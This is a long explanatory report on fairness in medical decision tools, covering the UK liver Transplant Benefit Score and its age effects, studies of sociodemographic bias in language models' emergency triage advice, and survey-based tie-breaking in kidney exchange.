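HHS defends the change by citing the same concern about race-based decisions as the 2025 executive order. That argument is weak here, because a hospital can use illness instead of cost without considering any patient's race. It needs data on race only to discover the problem.

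Hospitals may also find it harder to learn how their tools work. From January 2025, certified health record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, including its intended use, training data and performance. A rule that HHS completed in October 2026 ended this duty, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule also dropped 14 certification criteria and revised seven others to make certification easier. Hospitals can still ask vendors what a score predicts and compare the scores with their own patients' later illnesses, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power and staff to do so.

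## The UK liver score: whose survival counts, and for how long

The American care programme overlooked many of its sickest patients because its software predicted cost instead of illness. The formula that ranks UK patients for donor livers has a better target, how long people will live, but it counts only the next five years. For a 30-year-old, most of the benefit of a new liver comes after that.

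NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the formula in March 2018 as part of the National Liver Offering Scheme. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need. The new scheme ranks patients across the country, but only for livers from donors whose doctors have confirmed brain death. Livers from donors who die after their heart stops still go to centres, which choose among their own patients. According to NHSBT, the waiting list had 781 patients at the end of March 2025.

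### Who gets the first offer

Several groups come before anyone the formula ranks. Under the current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), super-urgent patients come first. Next are patients with hepatoblastoma, a rare childhood liver cancer, and a few other priority cases, followed by people who also need another organ. If the liver is suitable for splitting, children and very small adults are next in line for the smaller part. When a suitable child is waiting, surgeons must split the liver even if an adult needs all of it.

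Most adults are in the next group. When a liver reaches this group, a computer randomly assigns it to one of two lists. There is a 90% chance that it goes to the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, who are ranked by the Transplant Benefit Score. There is a 10% chance that it goes to patients with "variant syndromes", such as constant, unbearable itching, whose suffering or danger the usual measures of severity miss. These patients are ranked by waiting time, and the 10% matches their share of new registrations.

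A high score brings an offer, which the surgeon may decline. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports that one patient received 34 offers. Of the 4,924 transplants from brain-dead donors, 2,389, or about half, came through the score's ranking. Many of the other livers went to groups with higher priority, or to patients whom centres picked after doctors had declined the liver for everyone ahead of them.

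### How saving life became a formula

In November 2013 a working group began comparing ways of offering livers to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the simulations behind the choice in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They used past registrations to simulate who would have received each liver if patients were ranked by survival without a transplant, by survival with one, or by the difference between the two. They judged ranking by the difference to be the best.

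Few people would object to saving as much life as possible. To calculate it, though, statisticians had to decide how many years to count, and they chose five:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ W(t) dt

T(t) is the chance that the patient is alive t years after receiving this liver, and W(t) is the chance of surviving t years on the waiting list. Each integral is the time a patient can expect to live within the next five years. The score is usually given in days, so nobody can score more than about 1,826. It uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and type of liver disease, and six about the donor. Only patients who weigh within 20 kg of the donor are ranked, and the computer recalculates their scores for each new liver.

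The five-year limit came from a shortage of data, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups to a review of the scheme. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts. The dates in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* support this explanation. The original model of survival after transplant used data on transplants from 2006 to 2012, extracted in July 2014, so the most recent patients had only 18 months of follow-up.

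So a statistical limit became a moral rule about whose future counts. NHSBT's policy says its advisers discussed the principles with patient groups every year, but it doesn't mention any decision to put older patients ahead of younger ones.

### What a five-year limit hides

Suppose a liver would suit either of two patients. A 65-year-old would live one more year without it and 10 with it. A 30-year-old would live two more years without it and 30 with it. The table shows how many years of gain the formula would count for each patient if it stopped counting survival at different points.

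| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Older |
| 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Older |
| 20 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 20 − 2 = 18 | Younger |
| No limit | 10 − 1 = 9 | 30 − 2 = 28 | Younger |

The liver would give the younger patient 19 more years than it would give the older one, but the five-year score puts the older patient first. In this example, the order changes only if the limit exceeds 11 years, so doubling it to ten isn't enough.

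This is because both patients would outlive the limit if they got the liver, so the formula credits each with the same five years after the transplant. They then differ only in how long they would survive without one. The score's designers meant it to combine need with benefit, but for patients likely to do well after surgery, it mostly measures need. The pattern is less exact in real predictions, because some patients of any age die soon after a transplant, but it largely holds.

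### How age widens the gap

Age also enters the formula directly, through the prediction of how long someone will survive on the waiting list. A 2024 study by Attia and colleagues, which the patient groups quote, modelled scores using the records of patients assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh since 2002. About 1,800 patients had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list. The figures below are medians. UKELD is a UK measure of liver disease severity, calculated from blood tests.

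| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual measure, and the formula predicted nearly the same survival for both groups after a transplant. Almost all of the difference in scores came from the prediction that older patients would die much sooner without one. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list (a UKELD below 49). Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, before they could expect an offer. The allocation systems in the United States and in the Eurotransplant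 countries did not favour either age group.

Older people may die sooner at the same UKELD, since the measure leaves out much of what makes an older body frail. But the prediction is hard to check because nobody can observe how long a patient who gets a liver would have lived without it, which is a form of selective labels. Before 2018 livers generally went to the sickest patients, so these patients tended to leave the waiting-list data shortly before they would have died. Taken at face value, the data would make waiting look safer than it was.

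For the original model, the statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list. If three of four similar patients received transplants, the fourth counted as four people. This weighting works only if the fourth patient was like the other three. Very few patients wait more than two years, so the statisticians had little data for the rest of the five-year period. When they updated the formula, they replaced the observed survival curve with a simulated one based on other registries and known data. Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predicted benefits inaccurate.

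The predictions had already gone wrong for patients with liver cancer. By late 2019, the committee that monitors the scheme was concerned that patients with the most common type were getting few offers. NHSBT updated the estimates with newer data in October 2022. In May 2023 it also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the formula for patients without cancer, although the current policy still lists inpatient status among the 16 facts.

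### Fewer deaths, and a shift between generations

The scheme's main defence is that fewer people died waiting. Allen and colleagues found that mortality on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients lived longer from the day they joined it. Survival after transplant did not worsen. Several of these researchers had helped design the scheme, but Attia and colleagues, who criticise it, accept that short-term deaths on the list fell.

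Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 10% to 11% of the patients who joined the list in each of the three years to March 2017 died or became too ill for a transplant within 12 months. Since 2018 the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, the range was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after it. The pandemic disrupted transplants during part of this period, and changes in the supply of livers could also have affected the results, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the formula. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

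The ages of the people who received livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly, although the ages of those joining the waiting list did not. Attia and colleagues describe a shift of livers from younger to older patients, after which the death rate on the list became equal across ages.

Equal death rates are a serious argument for the scheme, because they suggest that before it older patients were more likely to die waiting, which many people would call unfair. But if older patients die sooner at the same severity of disease, a formula can't both equalise death rates across ages and give equally ill people the same priority. As with COMPAS, better predictions can't settle which of two reasonable measures of equality to use.

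### Four principles and what each would change

**Total benefit.** Someone who wants to save the most years of life should raise the limit well above five years or remove it. The patient groups ask for more weight on the years after the fifth, now that more data exist. This would help most young patients. But longer forecasts are less reliable, and a formula without a limit would also favour any group that tends to live longer. A woman could outrank an equally ill man for that reason alone, and a patient with diabetes could lose a liver to someone healthier.

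**Urgency.** Doctors often feel that the person closest to death should come first. A formula based on this view would drop the prediction of survival after transplant and rank patients only by how long they can survive without a transplant. In the example above, this gives the same order as the present score. The main difference would be for patients who are likely to die soon even with a new liver. They get low scores under the current formula, but a pure urgency rule could give them an organ that would have kept someone else alive for decades.

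The **fair span of life** view gives a 30-year-old a stronger claim than a 65-year-old because she has had less of a life so far, even if both would gain the same number of years. The formula would multiply each patient's gain by a weight that falls with age. In the example, the older patient's five-year score is 4 and the younger patient's is 3, so the younger patient would rank first if her gain were weighted more than a third higher. The weight is hard to choose because no medical data can show how much a year at 30 is worth compared with one at 65.

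NHSBT already gives children priority for some livers, partly because small bodies need small organs. It went further with hearts on 2 December 2026, when it announced much higher priority for children when a suitable adult heart becomes available, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Children had been behind adults in the queue for these hearts, and doctors and families had objected that children were waiting five times as long. Few people would object to helping children first, but it is much less obvious that the same reasoning should give a 40-year-old priority over a 60-year-old.

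The simplest way to avoid discriminating by age would be to delete age from the formula, so that two patients with the same disease and blood tests get the same score. But if age does predict death on the waiting list, more older patients would then die before getting a liver.

This principle also offers the best defence of the five-year limit. Without a limit, older people would lose priority for having less life ahead of them, which many would consider discrimination. But the present formula counts age when predicting survival without a transplant, which raises an older patient's score, and ignores most of the effect that would lower it, because that effect comes after the fifth year. Someone could defend using age in both places or in neither, but it is harder to see a principled reason for this mixture.

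All four principles can also leave out how people live while they wait. A patient who received a liver at 39, after more than three years on the list, told the patient groups, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another had planned suicide. A score based on survival does not count relief from this suffering as a benefit, and it can give lower priority to someone who is very unwell but unlikely to die soon. People with PSC are typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, so both their age and their type of illness can put them at a disadvantage.

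### The review of the scheme

British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients in March to contribute to NHSBT's review of whether to keep or change the scheme. The joint response followed in April, and 103 people signed it in a week. The groups wanted the age weighting reviewed, quality of life included in the formula, and the calculation examined by independent experts and clearly explained by NHSBT.

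The draft recommendations went a long way towards meeting these requests. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a reply to the draft from September 2025, describes several of them:

- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD;
- no use of age as an "unadjusted variable";
- standard extra points for certain diagnoses, in a single system that includes cancer and variant syndromes;
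- a simpler design that NHSBT can change quickly;
- a tool for calculating scores, and an appeals process.

A score based on need would remove the problem of the five-year limit because it would not count years gained. It would no longer put younger patients at a disadvantage by ignoring their later decades, but it would not give them credit for those decades either. The recommendation on age also allows age to be used in some adjusted form. Quality of life may be the hardest part to add, because PSC Support agrees with the reviewers that doctors lack validated ways to measure it in these patients.

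Derek Manas, NHSBT's medical director for transplantation, told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by December 2025 the review was complete and the work had moved to implementation (Manas, 2025). He named Ian Rowe, who worked with Attia on the age study, and Lisa Mumford to lead that work. As of December 2026, NHSBT does not appear to have introduced a new formula or announced a date for one. Patients have reason to worry about delay, since PSC Support says that some changes NHSBT's advisers had already agreed were still waiting after more than five years.

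### How a patient can learn of a score or contest it

PSC Support told its members that patients on the list would receive a letter explaining the scheme when it began. An individual's position is harder to explain, because a patient's score varies with the donor and their rank depends on who else is waiting that day. NHSBT has published technical papers with the statistical weights, which is more than the developer of COMPAS has done, but a patient would need considerable training to use them. According to the joint response, the weight of each factor is still unclear to patients. The calculator proposed in the review could at least show someone how a change in age or a blood test affects the score.

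The most useful question for patients to ask their transplant team is whether their score uses current information. The computer uses the latest figures the centre has sent, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* reminds centres that they must update them regularly. Someone whose blood tests have worsened since the last update may rank too low for the next liver without knowing it.

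Contesting the ranking is more difficult. The UK has a national panel for patients who fall outside the usual criteria for joining the list, but it doesn't deal with their priority once they are on it. The draft review recommended an appeals process for priority, and PSC Support wants NHSBT to introduce one immediately rather than wait for the new formula. An appeal would have to be decided before a suitable liver arrived, because a centre has only 45 minutes to respond to an offer.

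For now, the main alternative for patients with a low score is a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. Centres can give these livers to any suitable patient on their own list, and PSC Support says doctors have used this freedom to shorten the wait for some people with PSC. The charity wants centres to keep this freedom until a new formula has proved fair. But these livers are more likely to fail, so a younger patient with a low score may have to accept that risk to avoid a longer wait. The outcome also depends on the centre's judgement, which a national ranking was partly meant to replace.

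## Emergency cases: language models advising on identical patients

Unlike the UK liver score, a language model advising on emergency patients takes in whatever a nurse has written, which may include that the patient is homeless, gay or rich. People expect emergency care to depend on medical need, so that patients with the same illness get the same care. In most tests from 2026, a patient's race made little or no difference to the models' advice, but signs of poverty or homelessness could change it a lot.

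Doctors and nurses don't fully meet this expectation either. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits. Staff in that study misjudged about a third of the most urgent cases, and were 41% more likely to underrate the urgency of black men's cases than white women's.

### When a personal detail matters

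Equal care doesn't mean ignoring everything personal. The same detail can be essential for one decision and irrelevant to another.

| Detail | Can matter for | Should not matter for |
|---|---|---|
| Age | How likely chest pain is to be a heart attack | Whether a broken wrist needs pain relief |
| Sex | Whether abdominal pain could come from a pregnancy | Whether to believe a patient who reports severe pain |
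| Being transgender | The risk of a blood clot in someone who takes oestrogen | Treating a strained back |
| Homelessness | Whether the patient can keep a wound clean after leaving | Whether chest pain needs a heart tracing |

Each detail matters only because of a specific link to the illness or the care that follows. Sometimes it is a proxy for the medically relevant fact. Being transgender, for example, can be a proxy for taking oestrogen, but many transgender people don't take it, and a doctor can ask about the drug directly.

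A fair test therefore has to separate justified differences from unjustified ones. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes software for testing clinical models. The software includes a list, drawn up in advance, of the differences a doctor could defend for each trait and decision, and it excludes those differences from any claim of bias.

### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

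Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) began the best-known test in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Nine other models then answered four questions about each case: whether it was urgent, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The models received each case once without personal details and 23 more times with a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income".

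The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. It used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' institution. Half of the cases were real.

The table comes from the first version and shows how far a label moved a model's average answer from its answer to the unlabelled case, as a percentage of the full scale.

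| Question | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Tests | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Treatment | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% | 25.0% |

The models rated black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients as slightly more urgent. They recommended advanced tests such as CT scans more often for high-income patients, and less testing for low-income patients. They were more likely to recommend hospital admission for homeless and transgender patients. The largest effect was on mental health assessments, which the models recommended about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients and 41% more often for homeless patients.

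Comparison with the unlabelled case shows that a label changed the advice, but not which advice was right. If rich patients get more scans, either they get too many or everyone else gets too few. The researchers needed doctors to judge which. In the first version, two doctors reviewed cases in which at least five models had added a mental health assessment because of a label, and found no medical reason for one. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the published version, also reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

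One of those cases was a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most models added the assessment if the patient was described as gay, bisexual or transgender, but also if described as heterosexual. "Heterosexual" had this effect in four of the five examples that Omar and colleagues published. So part of the effect may come from mentioning sexuality at all, which would be unusual in a note about back pain. That can't be the whole explanation, because gay and bisexual patients got more of these recommendations than heterosexual ones.

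Marginalised patients mostly got more care in this study, but extra care can still harm them. A patient may spend an unnecessary night in hospital, or a doctor may attribute a physical illness to the patient's mental state.

### Separating bias from noise

Language models also change their answers when the case stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 16 unchanged cases through a model ten times, and its yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

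At a rate of 8.7%, two runs of the same 500 cases would typically differ by about one percentage point in their share of yes answers. Many of the differences in urgency, tests and treatment in the table above are about that size, so they are weak evidence against any single model, although noise can't explain the 25% figure. The pattern across models is stronger evidence because it appeared in all nine and held after correction for the number of comparisons, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

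Noise is a bigger problem for tests that count how often a label changes the answer. Let p be the chance that a model admits an unlabelled patient, and q the chance that it admits the same patient labelled as homeless. The two answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the noise, meaning how often the answer would change if the model were given the same version twice, averaged over the two versions. Only (p − q)² comes from the label. If p is 30% and q is 50%, the answers differ half of the time, but noise accounts for 46 percentage points of that and the label for only 4. Someone who only counts changed answers could easily miss this bias, even though the model admits homeless patients far more often. It is better to count each direction separately, which here shows that the model admits only the homeless patient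 in 35% of pairs and only the unlabelled one in 15%.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports both increases and decreases in the models' urgency ratings. When the researchers varied a demographic detail, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its rating in 26% of cases, but it raised and lowered the rating almost equally often, which looks like noise. A text-only version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed its rating in 75% of cases and raised it more than twice as often as it lowered it. When the researchers varied income or living conditions, MedGemma lowered its rating more often than it raised it. A small model with extra training changed its rating in fewer than 4% of cases.

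### Dizziness and unclear diagnoses

A patient's background seems to affect models' advice most when the medical facts don't settle the question. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models five questions about each of 100 invented emergency patients with dizziness. Each case had one version without a sociodemographic label and 33 with one. They asked every question ten times, which gave 2,040,000 answers.

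The largest differences again concerned mental health referrals, mainly in cases where the diagnosis was unclear. But this time the models referred marginalised patients less often:

- Black transgender women, by 12.2 percentage points;
- Black homeless patients, by 9.1 points;
- homeless patients whose race was not given, by 7.7 points.

Low-income patients were 4 points more likely to get a recommendation for a brain scan, whereas in the earlier study they got less testing.

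One possible reason for the reversal is that anxiety can cause dizziness. The models may therefore already have referred many unlabelled patients, leaving more room for a label to lower the rate. The two studies also used different sets of models. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't correct for this bias with a fixed adjustment, because a label that raises referrals for one complaint may lower them for another.

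The differences shrank when the case included clearer diagnostic information. Human bias may work similarly. Tiffani Johnson, an emergency paediatrician, said in the Center for Health Journalism's *How Bias And History Shape Black Patients' ER Experiences* that doctors' biases come out when they don't know what to do. So the easiest improvement may be to examine the patient properly before asking the model.

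### The patients that models invent

Another way to look for stereotypes is to ask a model to make up a patient. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason step by step before they answer, write 36,000 cases of 18 illnesses in the United States. They compared the invented patients with real US figures.

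For the median illness, o3-mini overstated the share of black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. An earlier study found that GPT-4 overstated it by 15 points. The excess was greatest for illnesses that people associate with black patients, such as sarcoidosis and high blood pressure. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the model chose a patient's race by noting that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures. Reasoning may therefore have strengthened the stereotype.

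This doesn't show that either model would treat two real patients differently. A model asked a hundred times for a typical patient can reasonably describe the most typical one each time, even though the hundred patients together look nothing like the population. The stereotypes would do more harm in teaching, because a student who learns from such cases may be slow to suspect sarcoidosis in a white patient.

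### Race and sex in newer models

The largest recent test of pain treatment found no sign that models disadvantage minority or female patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models short cases in eight versions, covering four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the 50 cases written by a clinician, nearly all differences in rated pain were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. When the researchers corrected within each model separately, six differences remained significant, all favouring black patients.

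The opioid results were less precise. With only six cases, the first part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. But the choice of model mattered far more than the patient did. For the same white man, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

The study also found that a single name can skew tests that use names to represent groups. One model rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men, but almost all of the gap came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. If the researchers had used only that name for white men, they might have mistaken its effect for a bias involving white men as a group.

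Other tests of newer models found that race had little or no effect. The 2026 models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested on job applications also showed no reliable difference in medical triage when only the name changed. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found that race and sex labels shifted the advice that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on dental X-rays, but the largest effect was less than 6% of one step on the rating scale.

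Older models did worse. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment by race and sex, and commercial models from 2023 repeated false claims about racial differences in the body. Young and Matthews suggest that developers' later training removed the most direct form of this bias, though they didn't test that explanation. The evidence on sex is less settled. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by the same two researchers, found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage answers from five commercial models. Noise could explain the lower figure but probably not the higher one.

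### The same headache in two postcodes

Social class still has a large effect on the advice some current models give. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described one patient with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and added a sentence about money, work or housing. These symptoms can mean dangerous pressure in the skull, so anyone who has them needs urgent care.

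Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 23% of answers when the patient lived in one of the city's nicer postcodes and in 73% when he lived in public housing, although it rated the symptoms as equally severe in both cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 63% of answers for a patient with private insurance and in every answer for an uninsured one. Wong concludes that all three models favoured poorer patients, but the evidence for the third, GPT-5.4-mini, is thin because its lowest rate, 87%, was for a patient with two jobs and no insurance.

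Wong then gave only a US postcode. Across six pairs of rich and poor areas, Gemini recommended the emergency room 11.4 percentage points more often for patients from the poor areas. Claude treated the two groups the same, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no consistent difference. None of Gemini's 2,100 answers mentioned the postcode, income or access to care, so a doctor who read the explanations would have seen no sign of the disparity.

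One decent argument for what Gemini did is that US emergency rooms must treat people who can't pay, while an uninsured patient may never get the specialist appointment that a richer one could book. Doctors take this into account too. But a postcode is weak evidence of one person's insurance, and a patient can't correct an assumption that isn't stated in the advice. Wong's best reply is that these symptoms were urgent for everybody, so the problem was too little care for rich patients, rather than too much for poor ones, because Gemini advised too many rich patients to stay away from the emergency room.

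### Background and ethical principles

A patient's personal details can also change which moral principle a model applies. In *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare*, nine models answered 100 medical dilemmas, each a yes-or-no choice between two principles. The principles were autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), justice, and utilitarianism (the greatest total benefit). The researchers repeated the dilemmas with 53 descriptions of the patient.

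Every model changed some of its choices in response to how the patient was described. The models chose the utilitarian option in 17.0% of answers for billionaires and 6.7% for a black transgender woman. They favoured autonomy more often when the patient was described as belonging to a marginalised group, and favoured beneficence and nonmaleficence less when the patient was described as wealthy.

Suppose a patient with a serious infection wants to go home against medical advice. If a model is more willing to respect this wish from a homeless man than from a banker, it may be showing the homeless man respect or giving up on him sooner. Either way, the two men would get different answers about their right to refuse treatment. Some of these differences may be defensible. Wealth could matter in a dilemma about scarce resources, since a billionaire can buy care elsewhere, but it has no obvious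 bearing on whether a doctor should avoid harming someone.

### An instruction to ignore irrelevant details

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant facts. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested this on six models with two epilepsy cases. In the first, a patient had collapsed and shaken uncontrollably three times, and the correct diagnosis was epilepsy. One version described a male banker from Texas, and the other an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. The added instruction asked for the most likely diagnosis "after all irrelevant facts are removed". The table shows how often each model was right in ten attempts.

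| Model | Banker | Banker, with instruction | Undocumented woman | Undocumented woman, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| All six | 58% | 68% | 13% | 42% |

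The instruction narrowed the average gap from 45 percentage points to 27. In the second case, about whether to change a patient's medication, it narrowed the gap from 25 points to 8. It worked very well for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. But it made Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers for the woman worse, and it reduced Grok's gap mainly by making its answers for the banker much worse.

Two cases are too few to show that the instruction works in general. The two patients also differed in sex, origin, work and clothing, so nobody can tell which detail caused the gap. Sex may have been relevant, because seizures with a psychological cause are more common in women. This exposes a weakness in the instruction, which relies on the model to judge which facts are irrelevant, even though that judgement is in doubt.

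Wong's more specific instruction told the models to judge urgency regardless of job, insurance or address, and to assume the worst plausible cause. This halved Gemini's postcode gap to 5.8 points and eliminated Claude's 37-point gap between insured and uninsured patients. Much of the improvement may have come from telling the models to assume the worst, since a model that does so will send nearly everyone to the emergency room.

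Challenging a model after it has answered helps less than it may seem to. Omar and colleagues challenged GPT-4o in 40 cases where it had recommended a mental health assessment only for a labelled patient. It withdrew 20 of the 30 recommendations for which it openly cited the patient's background, but only four of the other ten. Models often change correct answers when challenged, so a withdrawal doesn't prove that the first answer was biased. A busy doctor would also have to suspect a problem before raising it.

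### When ignoring social details is dangerous

Telling a model to ignore social details can exclude facts that a doctor needs. In parts of Latin America, a tapeworm infection of the brain is a common cause of seizures, so a patient's origin can point to the right test, although the normal brain scan in the epilepsy case made this infection unlikely. A faulty heater can cause headaches and nausea through carbon monoxide, and a model that ignores housing may miss this cause. A homeless man may need hospital admission for a foot infection that someone else could treat at home.

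A better instruction would tell the model to first judge how urgent the symptoms are, using a social detail only if it makes some illness more or less likely. The model should then use the patient's circumstances to plan care he can follow, and say which circumstance changed the plan. The homeless man would get the same urgency rating as anyone else with the same foot problem, and he would be given a bed because he has nowhere clean to recover.

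The model's stated reason may not be the true one, so a hospital could run each case with and without the social details and show the doctor any difference in the advice. The doctor could then decide whether those details should count. Random variation in the model's answers would cause some false alarms, so the hospital would need to run each version several times.

### From short cases to real patients

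None of these studies followed patients whose doctors had used a model's advice. A 2026 study by Jarrett and colleagues, described by Young and Matthews, comes closest to evidence from real care. It judged models' emergency priorities against what happened to the patients, and found that a psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and drug use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. In 2025, the Mount Sinai team planned to try models in hospitals and measure their effects.

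Short cases differ from real records in ways that could hide bias or exaggerate it. Few real notes begin by stating that the patient is black or gay, so stating it in a test may make a model unusually careful, or draw its attention to something it would otherwise ignore. When Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in a trial run, the models mostly copied it, so the trial could not reveal bias. Most tests also require a one-word or multiple-choice answer, while a real patient can add information or object.

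The greatest limitation of testing models on identical patients is that real patients' records are not identical. A nurse who doubts a homeless man's pain may write that he "claims" to be in pain, and leave out a symptom she would have recorded for someone else. Young and Matthews cite research in which a single sentence of stigmatising language made models recommend less aggressive treatment. A model could pass every test with identical patients and still give this man worse advice, because the bias was already in the note. To detect this, a hospital would have to compare the model's advice with patients' later diagnoses, separately for each group.

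## Kidney allocation: learning moral priorities from the public

The UK liver score ranks patients by predicted survival because a group of experts chose that goal. Some researchers have suggested asking the public instead. They would show people pairs of patients, ask which one should get a kidney, fit a model to the answers and use the model to guide allocation.

The idea is attractive because many of these choices aren't medical. A surgeon knows how likely a transplant is to fail, but has no special insight into whether a parent of young children should get a kidney before someone without children. For the method to work, people need fairly stable moral views that a model can represent. Even then, someone has to decide whether the majority's view is the right one to follow.

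### How survey answers break a tie

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, worked out the method for kidney exchanges. These serve patients who aren't compatible with their willing living donor. Two patient-donor pairs can swap kidneys if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Software searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets often tie, and then a detail of the code may decide who gets a transplant.

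The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four traits that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it should ignore. Respondents named age as relevant 80 times, behaviour that affects health 53 times, general health 44 times and dependants 18 times. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers kept only the top three traits. This also excluded race, which most respondents rejected as a reason, so the model could not learn a racial preference directly.

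Next they gave each trait two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That made eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each pair.

To turn the 8,092 choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. Each patient i has a score pᵢ, and the chance that a respondent prefers patient i to patient j is:

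P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The computer looks for the scores that fit the choices best, with the top score set to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
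| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

An example with two traits, age and drinking, shows how the scores work. Ann's donor can swap with either Ben's donor or Carl's, but not both. Ben is 30 and drank heavily, Carl is 70 and rarely drank, and neither has another illness. Either swap gives two people a kidney, so there is a tie. Ben's score is 0.103 and Carl's is 0.070, so the model predicts that 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60% of people, would choose Ben. The software picks the swap whose patients have the higher total score, so Ben wins every such tie, although about 40% of people would have chosen Carl.

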